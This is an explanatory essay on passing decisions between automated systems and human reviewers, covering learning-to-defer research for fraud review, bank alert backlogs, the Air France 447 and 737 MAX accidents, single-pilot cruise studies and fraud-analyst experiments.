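Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea of deferring some cases to a person to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on letting a classifier decline to answer. In the simplest version, the machine sends a person any case where its uncertainty is above a threshold. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores the person, who may be even worse than the machine at those cases. They trained the classifier and the deferral rule together and included human errors in what the training minimized. Later work has mostly been about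 the mathematics of that training. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that minimizing the original formula need not produce the best rule, and they proposed a replacement. Verma and Nalisnick then found that this replacement gave unreliable estimates of how often the person is right.

Ideally, each case goes to the machine or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right about it. Suppose the machine is 90 percent likely to be right about each of two payments, one for a purchase abroad and one involving a new account. An analyst who is right 95 percent of the time about purchases abroad and 80 percent of the time about new accounts should review only the foreign purchase.

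When there are several reviewers, the rule sends each case to the one most likely to be right. If one analyst is better than the others at every kind of case, the rule sends her all of them, which is more than she can review. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research has avoided this problem by studying one model and one human.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues, several of them at the fraud detection company Feedzai, built a system for assigning cases. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to get the best total result within each analyst's quota. This lets it save the strongest analyst for cases where a colleague would do much worse. The system can learn from ordinary work records, in which only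 one analyst has judged each case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case.

The fraud model was also trained separately from the deferral rule. Joint training does little to improve the model on cases it will probably defer to analysts, so it performs badly on those cases when analysts are away and it has to decide them itself.

The researchers tested the system with nine simulated analysts as reviewers, using synthetic bank account applications generated from anonymized real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1 percent were fraudulent. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, the researchers report that the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. It beat the rival learning-to-defer method in five scenarios. The sixth was inconclusive, and the system did no better there than assigning cases at random.

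Even random assignment can reduce the cost of errors. In one scenario with the researchers' central cost assumption, errors cost 4.58 units per 100 cases when the model decided alone, 4.0 when the researchers divided cases at random among the model and the analysts, and 3.4 when their system assigned them. About half of the improvement came from involving the analysts at all, and the rest came from choosing who got which case.

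In an earlier experiment on the same kind of data, assigning cases at random worked best for a mixed team of analysts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts and tested 300 combinations of team, workload and absence. The random method declined the 5 percent of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With the full mixed team, this produced losses of about 750 to 770, compared with 918 for the model alone. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes produced losses of about 770 to 790. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts were good at spotting them. Modeling the analysts did help when the whole team had simple habits, such as following the model's score closely.

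Neither experiment involved real analysts. In the 2024 study, each simulated analyst also had to do better on average than automatically rejecting every flagged application, so the study could test how to distribute reviews but not whether review was worthwhile. Real analysts also get tired, talk to each other and react to what is on the screen, and measuring those effects requires experiments with people.

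Routing by skill gives the best analyst the hardest cases, so her error rate rises and she may look worse than her colleagues. Alves, Leitão and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides data for retraining the system.

### Queues that outgrow the staff

A daily quota describes capacity only roughly, because alerts arrive unevenly and have to wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) adds a queue to the problem of choosing which social media posts people review. When reviewers fall behind, harmful posts stay up longer, and the verdicts the model learns from arrive later.

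In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues work out how the threshold should change with the length of the queue. Sending a case to an expert adds the cost of the review and the cost of extra waiting for the cases behind it. The machine should pass a case on only if the expected cost of its own error is higher than these combined, so it should decide more cases alone as the queue grows. In a simple version of their model, where the experts finish at most one case per time step, the cost of clearing b cases is proportional to b × (b + 1), so doubling a long queue roughly quadruples that cost.

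The same adjustment works for the review band. If each additional review delays other cases at a cost of w dollars, the fallible reviewer's band runs from (6 + w) / 402 to (14 − w) / 118. At w = $5, the band narrows to between 2.7 and 7.6 percent. At about $9.50 it disappears, and the bank would do better to decide every case automatically until the queue clears. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on question-answering tasks and assumed that experts are always right, so the method remains unproven on fraud.

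*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fraud-review queue for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. The central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9 percent of the value in accepted fraud claims in 2025, largely because the money had already been transferred elsewhere. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for review for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulation, a payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through, so a slow queue can allow fraud to succeed.

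When analysts' hours were poorly matched to payment arrival times, 52 percent of alerts under one fixed rule expired before anyone reached them. Matching shifts to arrivals cut this to 2 percent with the same total hours. The researchers also compared a fixed-threshold rule with one that took account of the queue. The fixed rule did better with a full team, but its advantage disappeared when the team was halved. The simulation closely matched Brazil's 2025 recovery rate but not the figures for early 2026. These effects could well differ in size at a real bank, although the benefit of having analysts on shift when alerts arrive depends on little else in the model.

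According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from NYDFS, New York's financial regulator, Block's backlog of alerts for possible money laundering and other suspicious activity grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate. Its new monitoring tools made the backlog worse because they produced more alerts and the company did not add enough people to handle them. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it to the authorities. From February 2021 to September 2022, the company took an average of 70 days just to open an investigation and 129 days to file a report. It paid a $40 million penalty to settle these and other findings.

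### Thresholds set by staffing

A bank that gets more alerts than its analysts can handle can raise the alert threshold. Some adjustment is sensible, since a long queue causes harmful delays. But if the cases just below the threshold are still well worth reviewing, the bank should hire more analysts rather than keep raising the threshold to match its current staff.

From at least 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank set its anti-money-laundering software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In 2012, the bank had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts investigators worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels."

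The bank had a good way to test whether its alert thresholds were too tight. Investigators sampled transactions from just below the thresholds and reviewed them as if they had triggered alerts. If a threshold is in the right place, those transactions should be barely worth reviewing. In November 2011 the bank's staff found that, over the past year, an average of 50 percent of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report, which US banks must file with the government. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

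Another of the bank's rules blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the new activity was. A review of three of the bank's detection rules found that the block had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that would have been productive. FinCEN later penalized one of the bank's officials and said the bank also had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts.

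The bank eventually rechecked six months of transactions without the limits. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that this produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That yield is much lower than the 50 percent in the earlier samples, but still substantial. The bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million.

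These were money laundering alerts, where a missed case harms the public more than the bank. A bank has a stronger reason to hire reviewers when it loses its own money to fraud. That reason weakens when the customer bears the loss, so the review threshold that minimizes the bank's costs may be too high to protect customers and the public.

### Errors among cases nobody reviews

U.S. Bank could measure what it was missing because its investigators had reviewed cases below the threshold. A bank usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment only if the customer notices and complains, and it may never learn that a payment it blocked was legitimate.

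Vorobyev and Krivitskaya use the term "blind spot" for blocked payments on which the customer gives no feedback. The bank's false alarm rate makes this worse because it divides the payments known to be honest by all blocked payments, including those with no answer. If a bank blocks 100 payments and confirms that 60 were honest and 20 fraudulent, it reports a false alarm rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could be from 60 to 80 percent. Honest customers who give up without replying therefore lower the reported rate.

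In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, an automated system gets feedback on its answer only when it sends the case to an expert. After a few lucky results early on, it may overestimate its accuracy on that kind of case and stop sending those cases to experts, which cuts off the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their method starts with a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy and relaxes it only as expert answers accumulate.

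A bank cannot choose which cases to automate from past results alone, because fraud changes. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that unless a bank assumes some limit on how fast things change, its records are consistent with the machine getting every current automated case right and with it getting every one wrong. If the bank makes such an assumption, it can get the evidence it needs by randomly auditing automated cases, but the analysts who review the other cases have to do the audits too. In Deng's simulations on three public datasets, the machine could safely decide 67 to 84 percent of cases, but people had to review 24 to 46 percent of all cases, including audits. The bank with a million payments a day would need about 4,000 analysts to review even 24 percent of them.

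## Taking over an aircraft when automation fails

A handover is when control passes from the machine to a person. The crew must then notice that something has changed, diagnose it, choose an action and carry it out. The aircraft keeps moving while the pilots think, so manufacturers and airlines teach them to hold a safe flight path before looking for the cause.

The FAA's autopilot tests, which use delays of two or four seconds, mainly address the time a pilot takes to notice a failure, and the test pilot already knows what has failed. In three airliner crashes between 2009 and 2019, the pilots reacted within seconds but had most of their trouble afterwards, when they had to work out what was wrong.

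### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of May 31, 2009, and crashed into the Atlantic. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its final report of 2012.

At about 2:00 a.m. UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed.

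At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers had detected a sudden fall in the measured speeds, so they dropped from normal law to an alternate law without stall protection. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was the pilot flying, said he had the controls. The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. He corrected with large sideways movements of the stick and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly.

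Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the copilot in the left-hand seat said they had lost the speed readings. He was right, but neither pilot called for the procedure for this, which relies on setting a suitable nose angle and thrust. The nose rose from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The left-seat copilot read out messages from the warning screen, then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose enough to slow the climb but not to stop it.

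After 31 seconds the left-hand display showed the correct speed again. By then the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. After 46 seconds the stall warning returned, this time for 54 seconds without a break. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall in a stall, with its nose still up.

The captain came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Within moments the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

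### Why the crew did not recognize the stall

The crew noticed the disconnection at once because it set off an alarm, but the changing speed on the displays was much easier to miss. The computers' specific check for blocked probes had triggered the change of law, but the warning screen showed no message about that check. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, in messages that quickly replaced one another. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

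The BEA found the first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain. The pilot was startled, and the faulty readings made the aircraft appear to have dropped about 300 feet. The BEA could not establish why he went on pulling. He had wanted to climb before the failure, and he may have been too absorbed in leveling the wings to watch the nose. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust shortly before the long stall warning and later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

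Two features of the aircraft probably misled the pilot. The first was the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show where to point the nose. It disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back by itself. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated a slight nose-up movement. The second was the stall warning, which switched off below a measured speed of 60 knots because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. So the warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

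The other copilot was poorly placed to correct him. One pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with an Airbus sidestick, especially at night. The captain had not clearly said who was in charge, and the pilot flying was the less experienced of the two. The left-seat copilot told him what to do without giving a target, such as a particular nose angle. At one point the left-seat copilot said "controls to the left" and took over, but the pilot flying took the controls back almost immediately without saying so.

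The BEA's study of earlier flights suggests that this crew was not unusually weak. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and none had carried out the emergency maneuver for it. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Their flights ended safely because they stayed close to their original path. In alternate law, an A330 roughly holds level flight if the pilot doesn't move the nose up or down. On flight 447, the pilots' own speed displays were wrong for only 29 seconds on the left and at most 61 on the right. The crew would eventually have had to act, because thrust was somewhat below what level flight required, but gentle handling would probably have got them through the period of wrong speed readings.

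Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew about the earlier cases. They focused on replacing the probes and considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path. Since those flights had ended safely, they did not notice that crews were not using the procedure.

### Startle and unpracticed skills

The BEA explains the first pull by the startle effect, an abrupt and partly involuntary reaction to a sudden event. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes another case from two years later, when a gust pushed an Air France A340 flying from Caracas to Paris to 0.87 times the speed of sound and an overspeed warning sounded. The pilot who was supposed to be monitoring disconnected the autopilot and pulled his sidestick back for six seconds, reaching three-quarters of its travel. He later said he did not remember doing so.

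That case supports the idea that a trained pilot can make a large control input by reflex. It doesn't show how common such reactions are, because investigators rarely study flights on which a startled pilot did nothing harmful. Startle explains the first few seconds of flight 447 much better than the next minute. The BEA suggests that stress also had a slower effect, making it harder to remember anything except simple, well-learned rules. The pilot flying may have recalled a nose angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall-warning procedure for takeoff, where it would have been appropriate.

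Flight hours are a poor guide to how much a pilot has practiced. The left-seat copilot had 6,547 hours, but the 204 flown in the previous six months included only nine landings and 11 takeoffs. The captain had made 18 landings in 346 hours. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had encountered stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. In the thin air at cruising altitude, the margin between the normal angle of attack and the one that triggers the warning is much smaller.

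This differs somewhat from the fading of skills that Bainbridge described in operators who had once been expert. The copilots of flight 447 had never learned this skill, and automation had left them no occasion to learn it on the job. There was also some evidence of fading. An internal Air France safety review, carried out after earlier events, had found that long-haul pilots sometimes had poor handling skills. In the FAA's simulator study, time away from flying had weakened pilots' ability to gather information, which is what this crew needed most. Practice at holding the aircraft steady would have helped them for the first minute, but they would still have needed to recognize the stall.

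The BEA criticized simulator training in general. Crews know the exercises in advance, so the sessions "do not promote and test the capacity to react to the unexpected." It asked European regulators to require pilots to regularly practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and to consider giving them an angle-of-attack display.

### How MCAS worked

The automation on flight 447 stopped and the crew had to fly the aircraft themselves, whereas an automated system on Boeing's 737 MAX kept operating while the crew tried to fly.

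The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose.

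Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer themselves with electric switches on the control wheel, a process called trimming. A trimmed aircraft flies level without constant pressure on the control column. If the stabilizer moves nose-down, the pilots have to pull back to stay level, and the further it moves, the harder they have to pull.

MCAS was active only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down if the reading from just one of them passed a threshold. On the accident flights, this movement lasted nine or ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again.

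With a working sensor, this cycle ended by itself. The nose dropped, the angle of attack fell, and MCAS returned the stabilizer to its previous position. When a faulty sensor kept showing a high angle even after the nose dropped, the cycle could continue for as long as the pilots kept trimming against it.

### Three crews with the same kind of fault

The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to compare three flights. On each, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor read too high from around takeoff. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started immediately. The speeds and altitudes on the captain's side also differed from those on the copilot's side. MCAS began to act only when the crew retracted the flaps.

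The earliest was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, on which the two sensors differed by about 20 degrees. The crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then turned off electric trim with two cutout switches between the seats. He turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. This showed which system was at fault without requiring him to know that MCAS existed. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to their destination trimming by hand.

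After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account mentions no report of the trim problem, which was the most dangerous thing the crew had experienced.

Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next day, October 29, as Lion Air flight 610. The sensors again differed by about 20 degrees. The copilot asked a controller what altitude and speed the radar showed, which suggests that much of the crew's attention was on the disagreeing instruments. After MCAS had acted twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement with their trim switches, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

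Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual. The FAA also told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches on March 10, 2019, after discussing them, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down. Its sensor readings differed by 59 degrees. The captain had only partly countered the first nose-down movement. He fully countered the second, but the trim left over from the first remained.

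The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level, with only manual trim available to relieve the force. The recorder shows two brief electric nose-up inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer in the cutout position. The crew may have wanted their electric trim back. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

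The first Lion Air crew survived the fault, but that doesn't show that pilots in general could be relied on to do so. The two Lion Air flights involved the same aircraft and almost the same false reading, and they ended differently because one crew thought to switch off the trim. The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches, but they needed to trim the aircraft level before using them, and a pilot who has just found the cause of a dive has good reason to switch it off immediately.

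Investigators have disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. According to Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report named the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause, and the American and French investigation agencies took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed both design and a lack of proper pilot training for the loss of flight 610. Designers need to study what the pilots did to learn what a crew is likely to do the next time, and this need not mean blaming the pilots.

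### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not and rated it "major," which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." The rating determines how strict a system's safety requirements are. Boeing based the rating partly on assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models and that were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

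| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the three flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement | The first Lion Air crew noticed the automatic trimming only after several movements |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls | The crew of flight 610 kept doing so, but MCAS kept acting; the Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement |
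| Countering the failure would not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level |
| Pilots would follow the procedure they had memorized for a runaway stabilizer | The first Lion Air crew and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but none of the crews did so at the first movement |

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator that moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. It therefore did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, and the pilots got no stick shaker and no warnings that the speeds and altitudes disagreed.

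Leaving those alerts out made the diagnosis much easier. In the simulator, the moving stabilizer was the only fault. The airline crews had been dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments since takeoff, and the stabilizer began to move only later, when they retracted the flaps. Boeing also expected pilots to recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots trimmed, so a crew could easily think each time that they had fixed the problem.

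The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It noted a similarity to flight 447, where a single fault had also produced many messages, none of which named the cause. The BEA had recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such cases. The regulators closed that recommendation in February 2019, about five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, with a response classed as only "partially adequate."

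*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It blamed "faulty assumptions about pilot response times", poor design, production pressure and weak FAA oversight. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's staff thought this was evidence against the regulations, since two compliant aircraft had crashed in less than five months.

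### What changed after the crashes

The FAA's directive after the first crash left MCAS as it was and relied on pilots to follow a clearer procedure. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months, and Boeing changed the software.

The redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the accident flights, they differed by 20 and 59 degrees. The system also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for pilots to control the nose with the column alone. With these changes, the outcome depends much less on how quickly a crew diagnoses the fault. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it also required pilots to practice handling such failures in a simulator.

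The NTSB also asked the FAA to change certification by requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. This request covered other US-certified airliners as well as the MAX, because their manufacturers may have relied on similar assumptions. The NTSB wanted better ways to test those assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts go off together. Back in 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

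A manufacturer could adopt much of this without new science. It could simulate the fault itself and all its consequences, and test ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is coming. The test would not reproduce real fear, and pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. But it would show whether they can find the right procedure among several plausible ones.

### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

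Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. European regulators call this "extended minimum-crew operations." The resting pilot would be away for two hours or more. An unexpected failure during that time would involve two handovers, from the automation to the pilot on duty and from that pilot to a crew of two.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two there throughout. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, conducted a large survey of pilots, and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated."

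Part of the problem is that the pilot may have just woken up, and earlier research suggests that a person's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. Most participants in one of the simulator experiments had difficulty following a rule that kept the waking pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and several considered it unrealistic. Some emergencies allow no recovery time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

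The pilot on duty may also become ill or fall asleep. In a simulation published in 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no sensor system that could match a colleague's ability to spot both the obvious and the subtle kind. Cabin crew visits would help, but with visits every 15 minutes, a problem could go unnoticed for most of that time, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. Fatigue is a more common danger. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

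A pilot alone also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the pilots found the error only when the other one returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are difficult too, because the pilot on duty cannot leave the seat and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, about as long as the proposed rest period.

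Some of the results were more favorable. Pilots flying alone in the A320 experiment generally found the workload comfortable. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a single-pilot period, but this comparison is limited because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers also cautioned that the experiment had few participants.

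The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to use to monitor the pilot and help the returning one catch up. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet justified flying with one pilot, and leaves open whether better equipment could justify it. Flight 447 suggests how hard that will be. The aircraft left its safe flight envelope in less than a minute, with two pilots in their seats. The captain took about a minute and a half to return, and could not then work out what had happened from the instruments and two confused colleagues. Under the manufacturers' proposal, a pilot who had been asleep would be in the captain's position.

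The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned the study, accepted its conclusion for current cockpit designs. In its 2025 safety plan, EASA turns to developing "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots, including systems that reduce workload and monitor whether a pilot is alert. It says it will consider new ways of crewing an aircraft only after these systems have proved their safety benefit in normal two-pilot operations.

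## Reviewing blocked payments and frozen accounts

A fraud analyst usually has more time to decide than a pilot, because a bank or shop can hold a payment while the analyst reviews it. The main difficulty is that the records often fit both an honest purchase and a fraud, and the customer is not there to explain.

### What an analyst sees and can do

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the review process at a large online retailer. A model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82 percent of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3 percent. Analysts review the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag.

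The analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's browser and device, the location of the internet connection, and the history of the card or account. An order to an address far from the cardholder's home might come from a thief or be a birthday gift. If the same card paid for a parcel to that address a year ago, a gift is more likely.

The analyst can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalation is much more likely to produce the right answer but takes far longer. The researchers used ten minutes in their calculations. The time available depends on the payment. Brazilian banks have at most an hour to review a suspicious Pix transfer, while a retailer can keep checking until it ships the goods.

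The retailer can use the results of these reviews to train the next version of the model, but it may never learn whether a declined order was honest. In an experiment in which its analysts could see the model's score, only 42 percent of the orders they declined were fraudulent. If the next model were trained to treat every such order as fraud, most of those labels would be wrong. Cases in which someone reached the customer make better training data.

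### Two experiments with the same three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether analysts do better when they can see the model's score and an explanation of it. Three professional analysts judged 1,300 real past orders that the model had been unsure about. The researchers, most of them at Feedzai, chose the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent.

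The analysts judged 200 orders from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the score added, and then 900 with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six pieces of data that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of producing such lists.

The analysts were right 62 percent of the time with the data alone and took about 60 seconds per order. With the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

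Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, then ran a second experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to their daily work. About 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent, the real rate among orders that reached review. The analysts judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions and could escalate a case. Two of the conditions used placebo explanations, which listed either random data or irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

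The researchers measured cost as the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They assumed that an honest customer would later spend three times the value of the current order, so a $100 order was worth $400 to the retailer. Wrongly declining that order cost $80 on average, based on a 50 percent chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the $300 of later business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order cost $300, which covered the lost goods, charges from card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud.

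| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Time per order | Accuracy, second experiment | Time per order | Revenue lost | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and explanation (range of three methods) | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s | 9.7–11.6% | 2.6–3.2% |
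| Data, score and placebo explanation | – | – | 81.2–82.7% | 56.3–62.2 s | 9.0–9.7% | 1.2–1.6% |

This time, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It saved them 28 seconds per order, partly because they escalated fewer than half as many cases. If the reported averages include the ten minutes for each escalation, as the researchers' method implies, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Lost revenue fell from 9.5 to 8.9 percent, too little to be statistically significant, because the analysts had mainly reduced their cheaper mistakes, which were declining honest orders.

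The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and the real ones did no better than the placebos. But they made the analysts feel more confident: analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, although losses were highest with LIME. A company that chose its explanations by asking analysts which they liked could easily pick one that doesn't help.

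Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reviews were worthwhile. A retailer that approved every order in the second experiment would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if frauds and honest orders had the same average value, letting every fraud through would have cost the retailer about 13 percent of possible revenue, so the analysts saved money, before counting their wages.

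The artificial sample is a likely reason for the different results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud will do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. The analysts' decisions fit this explanation. Using the data alone, they declined about 26 percent of orders in the first experiment and 22 percent in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. In both experiments they declined fewer orders once they saw the score, which raises accuracy when most orders are legitimate and lowers it when half are fraudulent.

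That can't be the whole explanation, because in the first experiment the analysts with the score also declined slightly more of the honest orders. Chance may also have played a part, since with 200 orders each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Both experiments presented the conditions in a fixed order to only three people, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The most dependable finding is that analysts worked faster when they saw the score, which happened in both experiments.

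### Wells Fargo's account freezes

The analysts in these experiments could stop only a single order, but a bank can cut a customer off from all their money. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued consent orders against two banks that had done this to honest customers. Both banks agreed to the orders without admitting the findings.

According to the CFPB's order against Wells Fargo, the bank used an automated system to identify accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. From at least 2011 to October 2016, it usually froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. The freezes affected more than a million customers, who on average could not reach their money for at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

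According to the order, the system identified accounts "for employee review," so employees apparently had some part in the decision, although the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" in its press release. The order does not describe how employees carried out the reviews. Even a careful reviewer might have done harm, because confirming that one deposit looked suspicious usually led to a freeze on everything else the customer had.

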